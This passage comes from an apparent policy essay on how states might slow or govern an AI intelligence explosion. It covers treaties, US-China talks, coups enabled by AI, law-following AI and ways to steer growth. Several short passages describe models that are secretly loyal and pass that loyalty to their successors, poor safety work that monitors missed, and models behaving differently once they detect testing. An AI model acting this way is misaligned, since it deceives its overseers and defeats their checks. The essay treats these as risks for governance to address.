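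The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They would also register and supervise any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. People could keep using today's AI applications.

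The draft also bans research that would advance towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Without this ban, algorithms would improve enough in about 15 months that a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be trained within the legal limit. But inspectors would find it much harder to detect a dozen mathematicians working on a better algorithm than to count chips. Scher and colleagues think their proposal would be enough if states adopted it now, but they also think that progress in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not exist.

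Ryan Greenblatt describes a less restrictive aim than a halt in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). His Plan A is a strong international agreement that mostly removes the pressure to race and spreads the development of very capable AI over perhaps ten years, with heavy spending on safety and security. This would delay AI's benefits less than a halt would, but it would be harder to verify. Inspectors would have to distinguish permitted progress from progress that was slightly too fast, whereas under a halt any large training run would be a violation.

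Critics doubt that states have time for either. Anthropic cites the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles as evidence that states can verify limits on a complex technology, but concedes that such regimes took decades to build. Fudan University replies that arms control usually deals with weapons that change slowly, while developers now update frontier models within months or weeks, so AI could advance several generations during negotiations. It adds that in May the Pentagon agreed with eight technology companies to put their AI on classified military networks, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to see. The missile treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

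These are good reasons to start small. Two governments could first count the chips in their largest known data centres, using technology they already use for other monitoring, and add devices as engineers learned to trust them. An agreement between presidents could cover this, whereas a formal treaty would need the votes of two thirds of the US Senate.

States outside the agreement would remain a problem, though limits on chip sales would make it smaller. Thousands of companies and laboratories work on AI, but few could get enough chips for frontier training if the United States, China and the chip-making countries refused to sell to them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that stopping the last holdout might require force, in which case the agreement would rest on the same kind of threat that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

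### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments had started talking about AI by the autumn of 2026, but their talks covered much less than a slowdown. Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led a first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations in New York, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two countries to tell each other about incidents. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side, and they are almost identical except that the Chinese one kept the term "AI".

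Neither government explained what would count as an incident or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. He added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold (VOA, *US, China plan AI incident channel*). Washington has no such federal requirement yet, so it could lack information to share with Beijing even if the channel worked.

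The channel could still prevent a war over a runaway agent. It would not slow either country down, and Trump made clear that he didn't want it to. After the summit, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

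Xi has sounded more cautious. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that he told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". This commits China to very little. Its government has not offered to limit its developers' research, and a country that is behind loses less by calling for restraint. But it gives American negotiators a public statement to test, for example by asking what China would let inspectors see.

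Trump and Xi met in November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific summit, and the main result on AI was an understanding about its military use. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had said how anyone would monitor it. The understanding also doesn't cover AI research, so a laboratory in either country could hand all of its work to AI without violating it.

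Trump's account of the meeting was inconsistent. In Shenzhen he spoke against regulation, but he later told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured some regulation for safety and wanted to work together on sensible rules, according to Shakil, Martinez and Rozen (2026), in *Trump*.

The officials' dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed its next round for 27 November, but by early December there was no clear public confirmation that it had taken place. The round was supposed to go further than the leaders had. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange comes closer than anything else the two governments have discussed to what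 a limit on recursive self-improvement would need, because they cannot agree to stop at a given capability unless they measure it in the same way.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship can support, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Trump's midterm losses have also left him less able to deliver what he promises. He and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

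## Who would check the state?

If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow AI down, each government would need more power over the technology at home. Successful state control might be worse than none, a more troubling possibility than the usual concern that governments couldn't use such power effectively.

If a government tried to control recursive self-improvement and failed, companies would remain much where they are now, but if it succeeded, a few officials might have sole charge of the country's most capable AI as well as its army, police and tax records. Voters can reverse an ordinary mistake at the next election, but perhaps they could not reverse one that lets a government rule without their help. Supporters of limits on AI companies argue that irreversible harm deserves special caution, so they have to apply the same standard to the state.

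The danger depends on how much control the state has. Officials who receive reports on automated research learn a lot but can do little with it. If they set speed limits, they can hold back every company except a favoured one. If they command the leading project, they have the systems themselves. A ban would keep those systems out of everyone's hands only if it covered the state's own laboratories. An exemption for the armed forces would give the government a monopoly.

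### Why rulers need other people

To seize power, an elected leader would need soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents and officials to keep the government running. Any of them might refuse, stall or warn a journalist. When Soviet hardliners tried to take over in August 1991, elite units did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Workers also restrain the state, because a government that provokes a general strike loses the output it taxes.

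*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes this dependence on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce as a significant safeguard against tyranny. AI could gradually remove that safeguard by taking over the workers' jobs. AI agents would probably start with work people do at a computer, such as reading intercepted messages, drafting orders and moving money. The ruler would then need fewer clerks and analysts, and fewer people would see enough to recognize an illegal plan. Later, drones and robots could replace some soldiers and police. If AI also produced most of the country's wealth, a strike would do the government little harm.

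Fear of punishment would weaken too. Subordinates who carry out a criminal order can go to prison, so they have a reason to refuse even if their boss is safe from punishment. An AI agent has nothing comparable to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would do its boss more harm than good.

Automation could make an illegal order much more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order has to pass through 20 people, each with a 10% chance of stopping it. If they decide independently, it has about a 12% chance of getting through (0.9²⁰). If AI systems that never refuse take over 15 of the 20 jobs, the chance rises to 59% (0.9⁵). These figures are invented, and real officials influence one another, so the true chances would differ, but replacing officials with such systems would still leave fewer people who might refuse.

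Soldiers will probably keep their veto longer than analysts will, because robots are harder to build and deploy than office software. Chan and colleagues likewise describe the automation of state functions as a longer-term threat. An intelligence explosion could make that automation happen much sooner.

### Three routes to a seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over an established democracy.

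The most open route is to replace staff with AI systems loyal to one leader. A president could present this as an efficiency drive. Nobody would have to hide anything until the leader gave an illegal order, and by then the people who might have refused it would have left.

Someone at an AI developer could also train a model to be secretly loyal to them, so that it behaves neutrally in every test but serves them when it matters. Recursive self-improvement makes this worse, because a secretly loyal model that helps to train its successor could pass the loyalty on. Several generations later, the armed forces might buy a system whose makers did not know it was compromised. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed Astra's poor work on safety research, and a loyalty that an expert had deliberately hidden might be even harder to find.

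Even without a disloyal model, the people who run a project could use their exclusive access to its unreleased systems to plan strategy, break into computers, persuade key officials or design weapons. During an intelligence explosion, a few months of such access could put them years ahead of everyone else.

Nobody has staged a coup by any of these routes, so there is no direct evidence of how well they would work. Chan and colleagues note that checks on power might survive if advanced AI spread widely enough, or if it helped defenders more than attackers. Both conditions depend partly on how many organizations have the technology.

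### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. (Forethought, a research organization, also published *AI-Enabled Coups*, so the two are not independent.)

Merging the Western projects would end the race between them. But regulation could also restrain that race, and competition helps safety in some ways, since rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the American companies pooled their chips, the United States might gain a lead long enough to let it pause at a critical point. But China might pool its own chips in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project.

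A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and better access to government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it could have more staff and buildings to protect. The government could instead provide strong security for several companies, or require them to have it.

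A single project would more clearly concentrate power. No domestic rival would have both the skill and the motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would also face no commercial pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would probably have closer ties to the White House, because a president with limited time can follow one project more closely than five. Legal checks could offset some of this, but a government can abandon them more easily than a company can escape its competitors.

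Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It describes its work as a rough research note and the overall effect as very unclear. Its firmest conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. It also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

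Whether a single project is worth its political danger depends largely on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose the project would cut that risk by a fifth. If the risk is 10%, the project lowers it by two percentage points, and does more harm than good if it raises the risk of an equally bad dictatorship by more than that. If the risk is 50%, the project lowers it by ten points and could be worth a much larger increase in the risk of dictatorship. Forethought puts the risk from misalignment below 10% and doubts that centralizing would reduce it significantly, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put it far higher.

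Events since 2024 have supported arguments both for and against a single project. Forethought thought governments could feasibly regulate the race between companies, but listed their failure to do so as one way it might be wrong. By December 2026 the United States still had no binding limit on the pace of AI research, which strengthens the case for a single project. However, the Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's limits on military use strengthens the case against it.

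### Private power

Defenders of state control reply that companies concentrate power too, and answer to fewer people. Voters do not elect the heads of AI companies and cannot dismiss them. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders cannot dismiss him either. Company insiders are also best placed to build secret loyalties into a model, and today only they have access to their companies' newest systems.

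This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks private development is safe by default. But a company that wanted to rule a country would have to take control of its army and police or find a way around them. A government already commands both but lacks the technology. The greatest danger therefore comes from combining the technology with command of the army and police, whether officials take over a developer or a developer secretly gains control of the systems it sells to officials. The armed forces could reduce the risk of secret control by buying AI from several independent suppliers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, but under a single national project there would be no independent domestic supplier.

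| Arrangement | Who can refuse an official's order | Who can inspect | Who can remove the leadership | Who else has comparable AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several private firms | The firms and their staff, at the risk of retaliation | Mostly people the firms invite | Boards and controlling shareholders | Rival firms |
| Regulated firms | The firms, with a right of appeal to the courts | Regulators, and legislators through them | Boards and shareholders, or a regulator if the law allows it | Rival firms |
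| Part public ownership | The firms, less easily if the state votes its shares | Regulators, and the state as a shareholder | Boards and shareholders, including the state | Rival firms, unless the state protects its own investment |
| One state project | Its staff and board, if the law protects them | Internal auditors, and legislators cleared to see secrets | The president, or Congress and the voters by removing the president | Foreign projects only |

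Regulated firms offer the best combination of outside inspection and the ability to refuse the state. Inspectors can enter a firm, and the firm can challenge government orders in court. That protection has limits, since Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms led to months of litigation and conflicting rulings. But a state project has no outside owner who could bring such a case.

The leaders of a state project seem easier to remove, because they ultimately answer to an elected president. But presidential elections are four years apart. At ten times today's pace, AI would make 40 years' worth of progress between elections. Congress can impeach a president sooner, but it would first have to find out what happened inside a secret project.

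Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting staff of a state project raise objections anonymously through a representative. This channel would have to resolve disputes as well as record them. Whistleblowers could get legal protection if they reasonably believed that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Urgent warnings would go to the project's board and to designated officials in the executive branch. That route works for warnings about a dangerous model, but if those officials were planning to seize power, the warning would also have to reach someone outside the executive, such as a committee of Congress.

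### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI agents replace officials who might have refused an illegal order, the government could require the agents to refuse such orders. O'Keefe and colleagues call such systems "law-following AI". These agents would serve their users loyally but would not carry out an illegal order or use illegal means to carry out a lawful one. Today's models can read statutes, look up cases and ask a human lawyer about difficult ones, so programmers would not have to translate each statute into code, as lawyers once assumed.

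O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the need for law-following AI with a hypothetical prison. A prisoner who must take medicine every day to save his eyesight insults a guard. To make an example of him, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under federal civil-rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. But an AI warden would not be a "person" under that law, and the staff it deceived would not be liable. In a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner could not sue the government directly, so he would have no remedy. A legislature could fix that by making the state liable for its AI agents, but damages would not restore his sight, whereas a law-following AI warden would not have forged the note.

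The main argument for following the law rather than a company's own ethical rules is legitimacy. Elected legislatures pass laws, and courts interpret them. An AI company's values have no such backing, and officials can plausibly object when a supplier's moral views override a lawful request.

Suppose that copies of a law-following model fill the 15 automated posts in the earlier calculation, and that the model has a 90% chance of recognizing and refusing the illegal order. Because the copies all make the same decision, the order gets through about 6% of the time (0.1 × 0.59), half as often as with 20 people. But anyone who could retrain the model to obey would raise that to 59%. Control over retraining therefore matters as much as how the model behaves when it enters service, and no single official should have that control.

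Developers also cannot yet guarantee that a model will follow the law. A model may follow it in tests but break it in use, especially if it can distinguish the two, and newer Claude models more often generate statements that they are being tested. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines this technical problem and the legal side, and looks to Spanish law for a precedent for giving AI agents duties without the full rights of a legal person.

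O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, record further objections from more than 40 scholars. Some feared that giving AI agents legal duties would distract from the responsibility of the companies that build them. Others thought that an agent accused of breaking the law would need some rights, such as the right to appeal. Strict obedience can also cause problems. People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and a weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. Yet few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits and prosecution would deter government AI less than it deters government employees.

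The hardest problem is who decides what the law means. An AI agent that always accepted the view of the government's lawyers could not check the government, while one that trusted its own reading could overrule elected officials by mistake. In an ordinary dispute, the agent could wait for a judge to rule. For a constitutional crisis, O'Keefe and colleagues cite a suggestion that military AI should stay out and leave the response to human soldiers. That would work only if the armed forces still had enough human soldiers to affect the outcome.

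A government can also do a great deal of harm without breaking the law. The advocacy group ARI (2026) gives the example of an agency that uses AI to build psychological profiles of people applying for disability benefits, then targets those most likely to give up an appeal. According to ARI, no current law forbids this, but most AI companies' terms of service do.

The group was responding to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given agencies a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. A law-following system could have complied, since the licence covered only lawful uses. But the draft would have removed the supplier's restraints without requiring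 the AI to recognize an illegal order. After two rounds of criticism, the agency issued a narrower final clause on 28 September, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

### Published rules and independent access

Outsiders can judge a government AI system only if they know what it is supposed to do. A published specification would state whose orders the system obeys, what it does when orders conflict and who may change its instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want such rules to forbid any help with a coup. They also would not let any one person direct enough military AI to stage one. The government could publish the rules on obedience and still keep targets and tactics secret.

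A specification is of little use if nobody can check whether the system follows it. GSA's March draft would have required suppliers to report, within seven days, any change they identified that materially weakened a model's safeguards. They would have reported only to the government, which might have requested the change itself. An auditor who also reported to Congress could compare the published rules with the model in use and search the model's training data and code for hidden loyalties.

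Courts and legislatures would need their own AI. A congressional committee could not read ten million pages of agents' logs unaided, and a model supplied by the executive might leave out incriminating pages. The committee would need a model from an independent supplier and staff who knew how to test it. Giving more institutions access also gives thieves more places to attack, so committees might have to use the most sensitive systems inside a secure facility.

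Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell other AI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. At the present rate, software improvements alone take about 15 months to produce a tenfold gain, and at ten times that rate they would take six weeks. A rule based on this ratio would therefore keep pace with an intelligence explosion, whereas a rule requiring developers to share models after a year would let the gap grow enormously. But the models sold might still be dangerous if stolen, so the buyers would need strong security.

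### Separating the state's roles

A government can be an AI company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once, and these roles conflict. As a shareholder, it gains if the company grows quickly. As a customer, it may want fewer restrictions on what the AI will do. But as a regulator, it may have to slow the company down or order more restrictions. Kalash adds that a state that owns part of a company has a reason not to challenge its monopoly.

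Any board seats held by the separate public fund that Kalash proposes would go to independent people with a purely financial mandate. Agencies would buy AI through open tenders and keep auditable records, and the company would get no automatic rescue if it failed. These rules would limit favouritism, but a president who could dismiss the heads of every agency involved could still get round them. The separation would be stronger if Congress or the courts had to approve such dismissals, or if a regulator could be removed only for misconduct.

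Under the final procurement clause, the government may test a language model for bias, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend its own use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An ordinary customer can also stop using a product, but a company that depends on the same government for export licences may take a suspension as a warning and change its models for everyone.

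### What has to come first

These safeguards usually need the agreement of the people they restrain. A president who does not yet control a decisive AI system might sign a law limiting its use, perhaps to bind a future opponent, but would have much less reason to sign after gaining control of one.

Audits for hidden loyalties have to begin before AI does most of the work of training its successors. Otherwise a compromised model could influence both the next model and the tools auditors use to examine it. Divided control over retraining and the duty to refuse illegal orders have to be in place before AI agents take over posts in the army, the police and the civil service. Officials could start by writing that duty into contracts. The September clause took effect this way, without an act of Congress. FedScoop notes that the agency can also rescind it, so a lasting duty would need a statute.

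Before a state project started, Congress would have to give the project's board legal powers, open a protected channel for staff to report to legislators, and make sure that someone outside the project had comparable AI. Recruitment of experts to advise courts and committees should start even earlier, because a legislature can grant access in a day but may need years to recruit people who can use it. The government should separate the roles before it buys any shares, because once it has made billions from a company, it will be reluctant to give up its influence.

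Legislators can leave other questions until later, such as how strictly an agent should follow minor regulations or what rights it needs in court. They will get some of these wrong, but they can correct their mistakes as long as officials still have to obey the law.

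## Can fast economic and technical growth be directed?

A state with power over AI research, and good checks on that power, would still have to deal with what the research produces. Systems that can do AI research can probably also research medicines, materials and weapons. A government that could not control the pace of research might still influence which results reach people, and how soon.

### A century of change in ten years

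Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the main case for very fast technical change. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's was growing at least 25-fold a year. Once AI did as much research as people, the total would grow at close to AI's rate. For a century of technical progress to happen in a decade, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. Slow experiments and scarce equipment might raise that to 10,000-fold. Even if AI's effort grew only fivefold a year, it would grow about ten million-fold over the decade. Forethought therefore thinks a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that AI matches human researchers and there is no agreement to slow down.

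If the economy kept pace, it would grow by about 22% a year. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour had grown 2.1% over the previous year, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Companies' heavy spending on AI had not yet visibly raised productivity.

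The economist Charles Jones expects any acceleration to be slow. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate. He calls such steps "weak links" because the slowest one limits the whole process. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), one of Jones's illustrative calculations shows output rising by just 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour.

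Forethought answers that overall technical progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. Mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine stood still. That is a fair point about knowledge, but economic output depends much more on the slow fields. A government could therefore face a century's worth of new ideas, including dangerous ones, without the wealth that usually comes with them.

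How long the weak links will last is uncertain. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its estimates of past automation rely partly on asking a chatbot which tasks machines had taken over. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks.

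### Amdahl's law and the steps a state controls

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much a bottleneck limits a speedup. If the steps that take up a share *p* of a process's time become *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1/[(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*] times faster. Suppose the steps that take 80% of the time become 100 times faster. They now take 0.8% of the original time, and the other steps still take 20%. The total is 20.8%, so the whole process is about 4.8 times faster. Even if the faster steps took no time, the whole process would be only five times faster.

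Governments control many of the slow steps. To use invented figures, suppose a new medicine takes two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work 100 times faster, the total falls from ten years to just over eight. If the regulator then finds a safe way to halve the time for trials and approval, the total falls to about four. The regulator's change saves four years, far more than any further AI speedup of the laboratory work could.

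Some of the waiting is unavoidable. Anthropic observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A government can shorten the wait for approval or let researchers use better early signs of whether a treatment works, but it cannot shorten the time a drug's long-term effects take to appear.

A state has similar control over physical growth through permits and construction. Forethought expects capable robots eventually to build factories that make more robots. This "industrial explosion" would no longer depend on the supply of workers, but each factory would still need land, electricity and a grid connection. Officials could approve vaccine plants first and delay a weapons plant without understanding the AI that designed either.

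The faster the economy could grow, the more output it loses to a delay. At 2% growth, postponing everything by two years leaves output about 4% lower than it would have been. If robot factories could double output every year, the same delay would leave it 75% lower. If a medicine would save 50,000 people a year, each unnecessary year of trials also means 50,000 preventable deaths, although approving a harmful drug too soon could kill more people. Companies may also move their trials and factories to countries with quicker approvals, and patients at home would then wait while people elsewhere benefited.

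These controls work least well on software. A company needs a permit to build a power station, but nobody needs one to run a program that breaks into computers or to publish a mathematical proof. A state that relied on its existing permits would slow many of the benefits of AI but do little about some of the quickest harms.

### Would regulation prevent explosive growth?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether governments could stop AI from making the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does today. They consider restrictions on large training runs, strict copyright rules for training data, and laws that reserve certain jobs for people, for example in courts and hospitals. They conclude that regulation might delay explosive growth but would be unlikely to block it for several decades.

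Their main reason is that a country which allowed AI to replace labour might multiply its output many times and gain an overwhelming military advantage. They therefore expect AI rules to be less like the regulation of nuclear power than like nuclear arms control, which has not prevented proliferation. Better software would also make AI cheaper to train, so enforcement would require more and more surveillance.

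Erdil and Besiroglu cite England's attempt to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left anyway. Parliament eventually gave up the bans. This is good evidence that valuable technology is hard to contain, but England was trying to stop foreigners from using the machines, not to slow its own factories. A spinning machine was also much easier to copy than the equipment that makes advanced chips.

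Their own arithmetic shows how much a law reserving work for people could slow growth. Suppose people keep a share *f* of all tasks and AI does the rest in almost unlimited quantities. Under one plausible assumption about how well tasks can replace each other, output rises by a factor of 1/*f*², because the workers whom AI replaces move to the reserved tasks. If people keep a tenth of the tasks, output can rise 100-fold. If they keep half, it can rise only fourfold. Over 20 years, the first increase requires growth of about 26% a year and the second about 7%. Reserving half the tasks could therefore prevent explosive growth, but it would leave the country with a twenty-fifth of the output it could have had by reserving a tenth. Politicians would find that hard to defend once voters could see another country choosing faster growth.

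But a state may only need to hold growth back for a few years, rather than decades, to prepare hospitals, courts and power grids. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation could cause a delay.

### Changing the direction

A government can also try to influence what kind of growth occurs. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) examines how to favour innovations that raise the demand for workers over those that replace them. In a basic version of the model, described in the paper's 2021 draft, a planner cares about both workers and the owners of capital but cannot transfer money between them. The planner can change their incomes only by taxing or subsidizing technologies. The best policy subsidizes an innovation if it mainly raises the incomes of the people who need the money most, and taxes it if it lowers those incomes.

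In one application, firms choose the share of tasks to automate, *A*. Total output is (*K*/*A*)^*A* × (*L*/(1 − *A*))^(1 − *A*), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. Owners receive a share *A* of the output and workers receive the rest. Suppose *K* is 40 and *L* is 60. Without a tax, firms automate 40% of tasks, output is 100, and workers get 60. If a tax holds automation to 30%, output falls by 2% to 97.9, but workers' income rises by 14% to 68.5.

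A government that could transfer money without losses would do better to let firms automate freely. It could leave owners with the same 29.4 as under the tax and give workers 70.6. But if a fifth of the money were lost to administration or tax avoidance, workers would again get 68.5. For this reason, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is most valuable where the social safety net is inefficient.

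In 2026 they added that the benefits of steering rise at first as technology makes labour less valuable, then fall beyond a threshold. After that, redistribution does more good than steering, because protecting jobs that machines do far better becomes too expensive. Any remaining steering should aim more at human well-being than at workers' productivity. A government that expects an intelligence explosion should therefore build a system of transfers before it needs one.

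The model assumes that the planner knows how each innovation will affect everyone's income, the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no planner could collect. Surprisingly, a tool that makes workers more productive can lower their pay if customers do not want much more of what they produce, and the 2021 draft suggests that this happened to drivers when ride-hailing apps arrived. Its basic model also leaves out foreign competitors and catastrophic risks. Extending the model to safety would mean taxing dangerous research the way it taxes automation, but officials would first have to estimate the danger.

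### Taxes, compute, prizes and purchases

The simplest change to the tax system would be to tax labour less. In INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek points out that labour is often the most heavily taxed part of the economy, which encourages firms to replace workers even when machines are not much better. He also proposes that public funders consider how a research project might affect jobs, and that workers have a say in which technologies their employers adopt.

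A tax on automation itself needs more information, because officials would have to observe how much each firm automates, though records of what firms buy may make this easier. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) starts from the fact that workers who lose their jobs spend less, which hurts every firm that sells to them. With ten similar firms, each loses only a tenth of the demand it destroys, so the right tax would charge it for the other nine tenths. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider manual work.

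Besides taxing what it wants to discourage, a government can encourage research it wants by giving researchers compute, offering a prize or promising to buy the result. Free compute helps projects that have no money, such as research on diseases of the poor, but officials have to choose the projects. With a prize, they only have to define the result. In 1714 Britain offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison solved a problem that many experts expected astronomers to solve. A purchase commitment also gives companies a reason to build factories. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries.

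| Instrument | What officials must know beforehand | Who pays if the research fails | What goes wrong if research becomes ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Which uses of AI do harm | The company | The rate is out of date before legislators can change it |
| Compute allocation | Which projects deserve it | The government | Officials must review projects every few weeks |
| Prize | How to recognize success | The researchers | The prize is far too large for work that now takes days |
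| Purchase commitment | What people will need, and how much | The developer | A better product appears before the factory is finished |

If AI makes design much faster, the steps that remain slow will limit overall progress (Amdahl's law), so governments would save more time by funding those steps. For example, a purchase commitment that paid for spare vaccine factories and trial sites might save years, while a prize for a vaccine design might save a few weeks.

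### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that officials usually learn a technology's effects too late to change it easily. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough to justify changing it. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For instance, companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and the United States removed the last of it from road fuel only in 1996.

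Acceleration shortens the time between discovering that a technology is harmful and becoming dependent on it. Suppose the harm becomes clear after five years, and the economy depends on the technology after 15. Society then has ten years to act. If both happen ten times faster, it has one year, which is less than the 18 months an agency might need to write a rule.

Adoption of new technology may speed up more than the discovery of its harms. Companies might install an AI-designed chemical in every home within 18 months, but if it caused a disease that took five years to develop, doctors would discover the harm three and a half years after the economy had come to depend on the chemical. A compulsory trial before general sale would help by delaying dependence until people know more. Trials and permits therefore have value beyond their effect on speed.

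Leaders would also have less time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical Cuban missile crisis that runs ten times faster and lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. AI advisers could help, but people would still have to read the advice and agree on what to do.

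### Remedies for the dilemma

Collingridge himself recommended choices that people could easily reverse. A government could license an AI system for two years, let a few regions use it first, and pay hospitals to keep their older equipment working. These precautions cost money and delay the benefits, but they limit the harm from a mistake. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found that it can be best to delay a transformative technology if some of its harm is irreversible (cited in Jones 2023, *The A.I. Dilemma*).

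Some releases cannot be reversed, because nobody can recall a virus or a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. A choice may also become irreversible without anyone intending it. If doctors stop reading scans because AI does it better, a hospital that wants to go back after ten years may have no doctors left who can read them. To be able to go back, the hospital would have to pay some doctors to practise a skill it hardly uses.

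Another remedy is to speed up the development of defences so that they are ready before the technologies they defend against. In a project called Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to its Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. In the first weeks the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and the main difficulty became repairing them fast enough. The early access still helped, because it gave defenders a list of what to repair. But a government that wanted the remedy to work would have had to hire and train people in advance to make the repairs.

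Weak links make this remedy more urgent because, as Jones points out, they delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward the harm. Production fails if any step fails, so an attacker needs to break only one. Someone with an AI system that is superhuman at programming could hack a virology laboratory long before similar systems could run a hospital. Chan and colleagues add that the order of discoveries matters, since models that can help make biological weapons might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

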